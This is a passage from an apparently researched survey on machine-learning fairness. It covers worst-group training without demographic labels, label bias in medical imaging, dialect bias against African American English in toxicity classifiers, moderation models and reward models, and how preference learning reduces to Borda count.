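minimise, over models, the largest value of R(g) among all groups g that make up at least a share α of the population

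Here R(g) is the average loss in group g. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues showed how to do this without identifying anyone's group in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They consider every reweighting of the population within a certain distance of the original, and minimise the average loss under the worst one. The distance is large enough to include giving all the weight to any single group of the chosen size. The worst-case average is therefore at least as high as the loss of each such group, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on every group's loss.

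This quantity can be computed from individual losses, by choosing the value of η that minimises

C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

Examples with a loss below η have no influence, and the others count by the square of how far their loss exceeds η, so hard examples get more weight.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in two dialects. A thousand crowd workers retyped tweets with the systems' help, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate dissatisfied users leaving and the developer retraining on data from those who stayed. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised median satisfaction among minority-dialect users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who stayed from 70% to 85%, but made results slightly worse for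 the majority. Ordinary training can make a small disadvantage grow, because when a group's users leave, the next model is trained on less of that group's data.

Several later methods look for likely groups first. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presented a method that clusters a model's internal features within each class, then trains a second model for the worst cluster. Just Train Twice (JTT, 2021) gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR, 2022) keeps the first model's features and retrains only its last layer on balanced data.

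*Beyond Metadata* compared such methods without giving them group labels for training. The table shows accuracy in the worst-served group.

| Method | Retinal photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training on guessed groups | 51.5% | 20.5% | 48.1% |
| JTT | 60.3% | 27.6% | 61.5% |
| DFR | 65.7% | 26.8% | 77.7% |
| DPE, which combines several varied classifiers | 66.9% | 39.1% | 69.6% |

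No method was best on all three datasets, and training directly for the guessed group with the worst results did worst on each. The comparison did not include an ordinarily trained model, so it does not measure how much any method helped. Using CAPRA's groups improved worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it lowered DFR's result on chest X-rays from 77.7% to 74.5%.

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose the final model. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) cites a finding that worst-group accuracy drops by 10% to 25% when developers use only average accuracy to decide when to stop training. *ProME* (2026) still uses validation images with group labels to select and repair its model, and *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses group labels for 3% to 15% of its validation data. *Improving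 Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports results competitive with DFR without using group labels for either training or model selection. If this holds for medical images, it would matter most to hospitals that record little about their patients.

Some evidence suggests that training on clusters can help real groups even when the clusters match those groups poorly. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the demographic groups in six training methods with clusters based on appearance. For the best method, the gap in AUC between demographic groups shrank from 0.082 to 0.067. The gap also shrank for four of the other methods, but grew for one.

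The paper proves that no demographic group's loss can exceed the loss of the worst cluster, assuming that each group consists of whole clusters. In the paper's own data, this assumption is far from true. Without it, a cluster of 100 patients with a 10% error rate could include ten patients from one group who account for all ten errors. The improvements are therefore experimental results with no theoretical guarantee. The evidence from Bissoto and colleagues is even less certain. Training for their pacemaker cluster raised balanced accuracy on known pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be chance.

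### High error without a group

An example can have a high loss because it belongs to a neglected group or because its label is wrong. Suppose η is 0.5, members of a neglected group have a loss of 1, and mislabelled examples have a loss of 2. Under the formula above, an example's influence on training is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds η, so each mislabelled example has three times the influence of a group member.

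Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2018. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) explains that it creates a conflict, because methods for noisy labels rely on examples with a low loss, while methods for neglected groups concentrate on those with a high loss. In *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023), JTT did poorly on a language dataset with added random label errors, even when few labels were wrong.

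The errors may also be deliberate. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied attackers who insert corrupted examples into the training data. In one case, giving extra weight to apparent minority examples raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Removing suspicious examples also removed genuine members of the minority, which in one case reduced performance on the worst-served group from 55% to 41%.

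Protecting every possible group also has a mathematical limit. Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and a model is wrong about 5% of people. The worst possible group containing a tenth of the population is everyone the model gets wrong plus an equal number of other people, so its error rate is 50%. That rate can fall only if the model makes fewer mistakes overall, so minimising it is the same as minimising average error. Training normally uses a loss that also reflects how confident a wrong answer was, so the two goals are not identical, but the worst group can still be a mix of difficult cases with nothing in common. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups it protects may not be those that have suffered discrimination.

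### When the label is wrong for the group

All these methods measure error against the label. If the label is wrong for a whole group and the model can predict the mistake, the group shows no excess error. In version (c) of the numerical example in the first section, the model under-scored every member of the group by 2 points and matched the label perfectly. Worst-group training would not correct this error, and a search for clusters with many errors would not detect it.

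Worst-group training would do harm in version (b). In that version, the inputs showed need but not group membership, and the label was 2 points too low for a tenth of the people. Ordinary training predicts N − 0.2, where N is a person's need. Suppose the developers know who is in the group during training and minimise the larger of the two groups' errors. If the model predicts N − c, the squared error against the label is c² for non-members and (2 − c)² for members. The larger of these is smallest when c = 1, which puts everyone's score 1 point below their need instead of 0.2. The two groups now have equal error against the label, but the squared error against need has risen from 0.04 to 1.

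Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested how wrong labels affect a model that classifies breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. For one scanner manufacturer at a time, they relabelled the images of 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories as not dense. The model could distinguish the manufacturers perfectly. When the errors affected Fujifilm scanners, which supplied 2.7% of the images, the share of dense cases the model identified on those scanners fell from 92% to 75%, while results for the other manufacturers barely changed.

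The researchers set the cut-off for calling tissue dense to give 10% false positives on a validation set. When the errors affected Hologic scanners, which supplied 89% of the images, the model found 89.8% of the dense cases on those scanners if the validation labels were correct, but 51.8% if they had the same errors as the training data. With the faulty labels, dense cases that the model had recognised correctly counted as false positives, which pushed the cut-off up.

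The researchers also added label errors to a random third of the images, which the model could not distinguish from the rest. The errors did almost no harm when the validation labels were correct, but when those were faulty too, the share of dense cases the model found fell from about 91% to 83% in all three thirds. An audit comparing such a group with the rest would find no gap, even though the group's labels have made the model worse for everyone.

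Audits that use faulty labels can mislead in other ways. Parikh and colleagues look for disagreements between a model and its labels, and found that this method underestimates severe bias when the model has learned the faulty labels. *False Confidence* (2026) tested software that outlines the bones of the neck against another model's outlines instead of an expert's. The measured gap between groups shrank but became statistically significant, because the automated labels removed much of the random variation.

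The remedy is to have experts check a sample of the labels from each group. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) compared a sample of labels that a program had extracted from radiology reports with radiologists' own labels. It found no significant difference in label quality between sexes or ethnic groups, but the labels were least accurate for the oldest patients, for whom the classifiers also performed poorly. Giving those patients more weight during training would also have given more weight to their faulty labels.

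## Offensiveness labels and African American English

Online platforms find abusive posts using classifiers trained on posts that crowd workers have labelled. These workers typically see a sentence or two, without knowing who wrote it or for whom. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Some of its everyday expressions sound rude to outsiders. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's parent company, scored it at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%.

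The writer's dialect is hidden from the annotator as well as the model, which can make the label itself wrong. With pulse oximeters, by contrast, the blood tests used as labels were accurate whatever the patient's skin tone.

Someone who knows the dialect could correct the label on "his ass" from the text alone, but reclaimed slurs are harder. Members of a group use these words with each other in a friendly way, but they are still insults when outsiders use them. No label based on the text alone can be right for both uses. If 100 people post the same sentence containing such a slur, 90 of them to friends within the group and ten as an attack from outside, the label "offensive" is wrong for 90 posts and "harmless" is wrong for ten.

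### Labels and errors by dialect

Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets. One has 24,783 tweets labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". The other has 99,996 tweets labeled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". They estimated each tweet's dialect with a detector from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), trained on the locations of millions of tweets and census data on race. The more a tweet's words resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

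They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets not used in training. The false alarms in the table are tweets that the classifier labeled offensive or abusive but the annotators did not.

| Training data | Measure | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Smaller collection | False alarms, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
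| Larger collection | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Larger collection | False alarms, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate for AAE than for White-aligned English, so an audit of overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Annotators had labeled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, and a classifier that labels nearly everything offensive will usually match their labels. If that share had been lower, the false alarms alone would have pushed the error rate above 5.7%. The false-alarm rates also don't count harmless AAE tweets that both the annotators and the classifier labeled offensive.

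The pattern also appeared in a collection of 56 million other tweets, where the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular open toxicity model scored AAE text as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as standard English.

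### Telling annotators about the writer

To find out how the missing variable affected the labels, Sap and colleagues gave it to some of the annotators. They collected five new annotations for each of 1,351 tweets from the two collections under each of three conditions, with different workers in each condition. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, according to the detector. A third learned the likely race of the writer, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. All the workers said whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets, rather than "maybe" or "no".

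| What workers knew | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in each row, so differences in content cannot explain the changes. Telling workers the writer's likely race reduced "yes" answers to the broader question by more than a quarter. All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were offended themselves.

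However, the instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples. Sap and colleagues raise the possibility that some workers changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompts can sometimes encourage annotators' biases instead of suppressing them. The experiment shows that the labels depended on what annotators knew about the writer. The further claim that the informed labels are better relies on linguists' research into how AAE speakers use these words.

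If the old labels are kept, giving the classifier the writer's dialect would only help it reproduce the annotators' mistake, as in version (a) of the first section's example. A tweet's wording already reveals much about its dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) instead trains the classifier to rely less on dialect. It argues that this may be necessary even with perfect labels, because a model can exaggerate a chance association between AAE and abuse. But readers also use dialect to recognize that "his ass" is harmless. New labels from informed annotators would avoid that problem.

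### Unreliable detectors and real differences

Most of this evidence depends on software that guesses a tweet's dialect from its words. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) points out that AAE is a single name for many varieties, which differ by region, gender and other factors. The detector's estimates correlated at only 0.21 with Twitter users' self-reported race. Random errors would tend to shrink the measured gap between dialects. It would be more worrying if the detector recognised AAE partly by words that annotators find rude, because it would then select the rudest tweets and make the gap look larger than it is.

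To avoid relying on the detector, Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race. The gap was smaller but remained, with an average probability of "offensive" of 20.0% for Black writers and 13.5% for White writers. They also recalculated the correlations repeatedly, each time removing all tweets that contained a particular word. Almost all of the correlations held, but the one between AAE and the label "hateful" in the larger collection fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained a reclaimed form of the n-word.

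Another objection is that the AAE tweets in these collections may really be more offensive. The smaller collection began with a Twitter search for terms from a hate speech database, so a tweet could be included because it contained a listed word. Tweets found this way are not a fair sample of any dialect. Sap and colleagues say they assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

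The annotator experiment is the best reply because it does not depend on that assumption. It shows that missing information produced some of the "offensive" labels, but not how much of the gap between dialects this explains, because the paper gives these percentages only for AAE tweets. Workers who knew the writer's likely race still said that 30.1% of the tweets could offend someone, and some of those tweets may offend readers of any background. The labels are biased, but the evidence does not support requiring a classifier to flag equal shares of tweets in each dialect.

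### The annotators' own beliefs

Annotators' ratings can depend on their own attitudes as well as on their ignorance of who wrote the text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in AAE and five contained swear words. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and the AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09). The squared correlations show that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts.

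Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, contrary to the researchers' expectations. This suggests that hiring more Black annotators might improve the labels on AAE less than telling every annotator about the dialect. But the test was small, with five AAE posts and about 80 Black participants. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, which could include slurs. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did.

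A classifier's scores may reflect these attitudes. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings given by people low in such beliefs. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

### Predicting the judgement of the people concerned

Developers usually combine several annotators' labels by majority vote or averaging, which hides any disagreement between groups. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) instead trains a model to predict each annotator's label separately. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) predicts how offensive a text would seem to the group it is about, even if that group supplied few of the annotators.

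One part of their system identifies the group a text may harm. The other predicts how each annotator in that group would rate the text, using the text, the annotator's demographic details and a short survey about their experience online. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's average error for the group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. It also predicted disagreement within the group better, which helps a moderator see when members are divided.

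The first part is a weak point because, in a check of 100 texts, it identified exactly the right groups for only 58 and at least partly the right groups for 81. Collecting personal details also raises privacy concerns, but Fleisig and colleagues found that knowing annotators' race, the social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem worked about as well as full demographic information. They warn that predictions can treat a group as if all its members agreed, and that predictions do not replace recruiting annotators from the group.

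This method works better for insults than for the problem with AAE. A harmless tweet about someone's weekend is not about any demographic group, so there is no such group whose judgement the system should predict. Developers would instead need to predict how speakers of the writer's dialect understand the tweet, and the dataset would have to record which annotators speak it.

### Moderation by language models

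Platforms are now replacing older classifiers such as Perspective, which is being retired, with language models that follow a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), in which members of the relevant communities had judged uses of the n-word, a homophobic slur and the b-word. The systems' agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lowest for the n-word. WildGuard, a model that screens requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

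Part of this disagreement arises because the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, whereas a system such as WildGuard received only the post. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* found that annotators relied more on the writer's identity for the b-word and the homophobic slur, and more on whether the post seemed derogatory for the n-word. The general-purpose models in the test, including GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

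Chance and Chang also gave the systems definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which improved some models' results and worsened others'. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, they added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model had mostly become more lenient, without becoming better at telling the two apart.

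Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that making a system more lenient toward a dialect also reduces its speakers' protection from abuse. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators and found that one flagged harmless AAE prompts too often, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful content in AAE phrasing.

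Telling a language model which dialect a text is in does not help as reliably as it did with human annotators. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as politeness and intelligence. Each pair had the same meaning, with one tweet in AAE and the other in standard English. The models generally rated the AAE tweets less favourably. Naming the dialects widened the gap for two of the three models when they saw both tweets together, but narrowed it for two when they saw one tweet at a time. A developer who uses language models as annotators would therefore have to test whether naming the dialect helps.

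### Reward models

A reward model could handle AAE badly even if nobody had labelled a text as offensive. The people who compare chatbot answers may have seen little AAE, and the model may fail to recognise a good answer written in it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and answers into AAE, then measured how often each model gave the preferred answer the higher score.

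Every model was less accurate in AAE. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. The most accurate model fell from 89% to 85%. When the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model switched from favouring a refusal to favouring an answer that gave a PIN.

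The conversion may account for some of this. In earlier tests, AAE-speaking students rated the spelling rules highly for preserving meaning but only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same text in the two dialects. When software had produced the AAE, all 17 models scored the mainstream English higher. With 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the mainstream English higher and two showed no significant difference. Those pairs were mostly tweets, with no prompt, so they are an unusual test for a reward model. Even so, they make it hard to argue that reward models simply score AAE lower. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a problem, but the test needs to be repeated with AAE written by its speakers.

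Later work suggests that odd spelling may not be the whole explanation. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that language models lost 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on reasoning problems in AAE, but at most 1.2 points when the problems contained random typing errors or were in another language. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, still did worse on AAE.

Yang also tested ten newer reward models by putting the same question in both dialects and keeping the correct answer unchanged. Eight gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small. On average, the models scored standard English higher for algorithm problems and AAE higher for logic and planning. These differences may not affect a chatbot, since its training depends only on the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test avoids this problem because it compares two answers to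 one prompt.

A reward model can also influence the dialect of the reply. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored a mainstream reply above an AAE one. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar tendency in language models. Even after a passage in AAE, all six models it tested assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one. The study does not trace this to reward models, and one model, Gemma-3, chose the AAE continuation 63% of the time in a multiple-choice version of the test.

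Whether a standard English reply is a failure depends on what the user wants. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. They also stress that speakers' views vary widely.

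## Reward models trained on comparisons from anonymous people

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who made the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what that score measures when the people differ or choose for different reasons.

In their model, u(a, z) is the utility of answer a, meaning how good it is, in hidden context z, which the reward model never receives. An annotator in context z picks the answer with the higher utility, or picks at random if the two are equal. Across the mix of contexts in the data, the probability that annotators prefer a to b is

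p(a, b) = P[u(a, z) > u(b, z)] + ½ P[u(a, z) = u(b, z)]

Siththaranjan and colleagues list four sources of hidden context. Annotators may have different needs or tastes, in which case z identifies the annotator. They may know something the system does not, such as the day of the week. Developers may pool comparisons made by different standards, for instance by asking for the more helpful answer in one batch and the less harmful one in another. People also misjudge answers, and z can include those random errors. This definition is broad enough to cover a careless click as well as a student's need for money, although only the need for money marks an unseen group.

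### The college-aid example in numbers

Suppose that 80% of the college chatbot's users come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of utility when it mentions the Pell Grant, because the information wastes their time. The other 20% gain 20 units. Leaving the grant out gives everyone 0. The average utility of mentioning it is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

Yet four in five comparisons favor the answer that leaves out the grant. With only these two answers to compare, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly by scoring that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The gap would be the same whether low-income users gained 2 units or 2,000, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Leaving the grant out is better on average if those users gain 2 units, but worse if they gain more than 4.

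The next stage of training can magnify the result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for a chatbot that has learned perfectly from its reward model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

The number β is larger when developers penalize the new chatbot less for differing from the original. If the original mentioned the grant half the time, the new one mentions it 20% of the time when β is 1 and 0.1% of the time when β is 5. A fifth of the users wanted the information, and when β is 5, almost none of them get it.

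The annotators' choices are honest, so recording family income and giving it to both the reward model and the chatbot would solve the problem. Adding race to the health-cost model, by contrast, did not solve the problem there.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

With more than two answers, the outcome depends on how each answer does against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. It is the average probability that annotators prefer an answer to the other answers:

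BC(a) = [sum over all c ≠ a of p(a, c)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers. (The paper also counts each answer as tying with itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.)

The proof is short. Let r(a) be the score that training gives to answer a, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of x. Training minimises the usual logistic loss over all pairs of answers, plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which stops the scores from growing without limit. At the minimum, the derivative of this total with respect to each score is zero. If λ absorbs the constant factors, that condition is

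λ r(a) + sum over c ≠ a of [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0

Move the p(a, c) terms to the other side, where they add up to (n − 1) × BC(a). Then add σ(0), which is ½, to both sides, so that the remaining sum includes a itself:

(n − 1) × BC(a) + ½ = λ r(a) + sum over all c of σ(r(a) − r(c))

The right-hand side is h(r(a)), where h(t) = λt + sum over all c of σ(t − r(c)). The function h is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

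Without the penalty, the equation means that the number of wins the scores predict for each answer equals the number it actually had. The proof holds even if people don't choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it before Bradley and Terry did but assumed that the formula was true. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that developers adopt this voting rule even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

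### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility rank answers in the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's utility. Each answer's deviation from its average utility must have the same distribution and be independent of the other answers' deviations. The difference between two deviations must also have some chance of being very small, so that even a slight advantage in average utility affects the choices. Of two answers, the one with the higher average is then at least as likely as the other to beat any third answer, and more likely than not to win a direct comparison between the two, so its Borda count is higher.

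Random slips of judgement could plausibly satisfy the conditions, but the grant example does not, because the remainder is −4.2 for high-income users and +16.8 for low-income users when the chatbot mentions the grant, and zero for everyone when it doesn't. Independence is also unlikely when annotators belong to groups, since a student who needs one answer about financial aid probably needs others. The two rankings can still agree when the conditions fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

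The problem can arise even when most people prefer the better option. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with an example of three answers, set out below by group.

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 60% | 65% | 25% |

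In every pair, a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility: 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. But b has the highest Borda count because it beats c so often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted without a penalty gives scores of about 1.03 to a, 1.17 to b and 0 to c. Those scores imply that 46% of people would choose a over b, but 60% do.

If c were not a candidate, a would win. An answer that hardly anyone wants can determine which of the other two the chatbot learns to give, and adding several rewordings of c would increase b's lead. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions in the training data may have little to do with what people want.

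In Halpern and colleagues' terms, Borda count favours b for its broad acceptability over a, which has deeper support. They add that critics have long accused the rule of preferring bland options. But it can also pass over a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which the option with the highest total utility is nobody's first choice. The college chatbot could face such a case if it could also mention the grant in one line. Suppose this has a utility of −0.1 for high-income users and 18 for low-income users. Its average utility is 3.52, the highest of the three options. But everyone ranks it second, so its Borda count is 50%, and it loses to leaving the grant out, which scores 80%.

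Another result in Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper explains both outcomes. Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking, then averaging the percentiles across people. For everyone, the single line about the grant is nearly as good as the best option, but percentiles depend only on rank, so the average doesn't reflect how small the gap is. Percentiles also shrink very large gains and losses.

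Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the table, that would rank answer a first. In the grant example, it would do more harm, because the vote would remove the low-income users' choices from the data and the reward model would learn from what looked like unanimous choices.

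The theorem also describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models must score answers that nobody has compared, so they rely on features that answers share. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three answers whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear function of this feature can never score the middle answer highest, even if every annotator prefers it. They also introduce a training method designed to respect unanimous and majority preferences. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, the linear reward trained this way violated 16% fewer of these preferences than one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry method. Large reward models are far more flexible than linear ones, so this result is only weak evidence of how often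 they contradict a consensus.

### Whether following the majority is an error

Whether a ranking is wrong depends on the aim. The college chatbot should mention the grant if its developers want to do as much good as possible in total, but not if they want each answer to please as many users as possible. The first aim better fits the chatbot's purpose, which is to help students get through college admissions. Giving priority to the worst-off would also favor mentioning the grant, since the students who cannot afford college are the ones who need the information.

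*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) connects such choices to what developers think annotators are for. Annotators might extend the developers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide for a wider population. If they only extend the developers' judgement, a dissenting label may well be a mistake, and averaging it away is reasonable. The paper uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for ignoring a minority's preferences when it is ethically important to consider them. Developers can cause this by discarding outliers as noise when they meant the annotators to represent the population. In the grant example, a rich student's choice is good evidence of what helps rich students but no evidence of what helps poor ones.

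When the stakes are equal, following the majority is easier to defend. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a case where 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. If the chatbot must treat everyone alike and both groups care equally, direct answers are the better choice. But the paper argues that the losses accumulate for people who are often in the minority. If users split 60 to 40 on three unrelated matters of style and the chatbot follows the majority each time, about 22% of them get what they want on all three and about 6% get it on none.

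Maximising average utility can also be dangerous. If 1% of users would gain 200 units from an answer that insults a group they hate, and everyone else would lose 1, the average gain is about 1 unit. A chatbot that maximised average utility would therefore give the insulting answer, even though users would vote against it by 99 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". In the grant example, the same arithmetic protects a group with a serious need. Developers have to judge which gains ought to count, because neither averaging nor voting distinguishes the two cases.

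Nash welfare is another alternative to voting, besides average utility. It multiplies people's utilities together instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers have the same average utility, but the first has higher Nash welfare.

Voting limits any one person's influence, but it can reward lying. In the table of three answers, the 60% who like a best could make it win by claiming to prefer c to b. That would lower b's Borda count to 35% and raise c's to 55%, leaving a in the lead with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have the same incentive to lie when their choices train a reward model.

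All of these rules assume that annotators' choices express real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's view of whether the content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who follows the majority may therefore still have trouble finding out what the majority wants.

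### Giving each answer a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL) to help developers find where hidden context matters. DPL predicts a spread of utilities for each answer instead of one score. The spread represents how the answer's utility changes with the hidden context, so more data won't necessarily eliminate it.

One version of DPL predicts a bell curve for each answer, with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a). It then calculates

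P(a preferred to b) = Φ[(μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced utility values (ten in the language-model tests). It can represent an answer that some people love and others hate, which a bell curve cannot. Both versions learn by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

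To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers adapted r², a familiar statistic from regression:

r² = (variance of mean utility across answers) / (variance of mean utility across answers + average variance within answers)

The statistic r² is the share of the variation in utility that the visible features explain. If hidden context made no difference, each answer would have a single utility and r² would be 1.

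The first test used artificial data in which the answers were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility equals its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, half the people get twice the number and the other half get nothing. The average utility therefore equals the number throughout, and the best answer is 1. But answer 1 has a Borda count of 55%, compared with about 90% for an answer just below 0.8. As expected from the theorem, the scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed Borda count. DPL correctly gave wide spreads to the answers above 0.8. The r² computed from the true utilities is 0.34, so hidden context causes about two thirds of the variation.

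For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on a public Anthropic dataset. The dataset's annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When developers pool the two kinds of judgement, the standard behind each choice becomes hidden context.

| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
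| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict, since each gave its lowest r² for the pooled data. But their values for each dataset differ so much that a single r² means little without another to compare it with. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. To make this harder, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The test shows that DPL can detect a strong conflict that researchers have deliberately hidden, which is easier than finding an unknown minority among the annotators.

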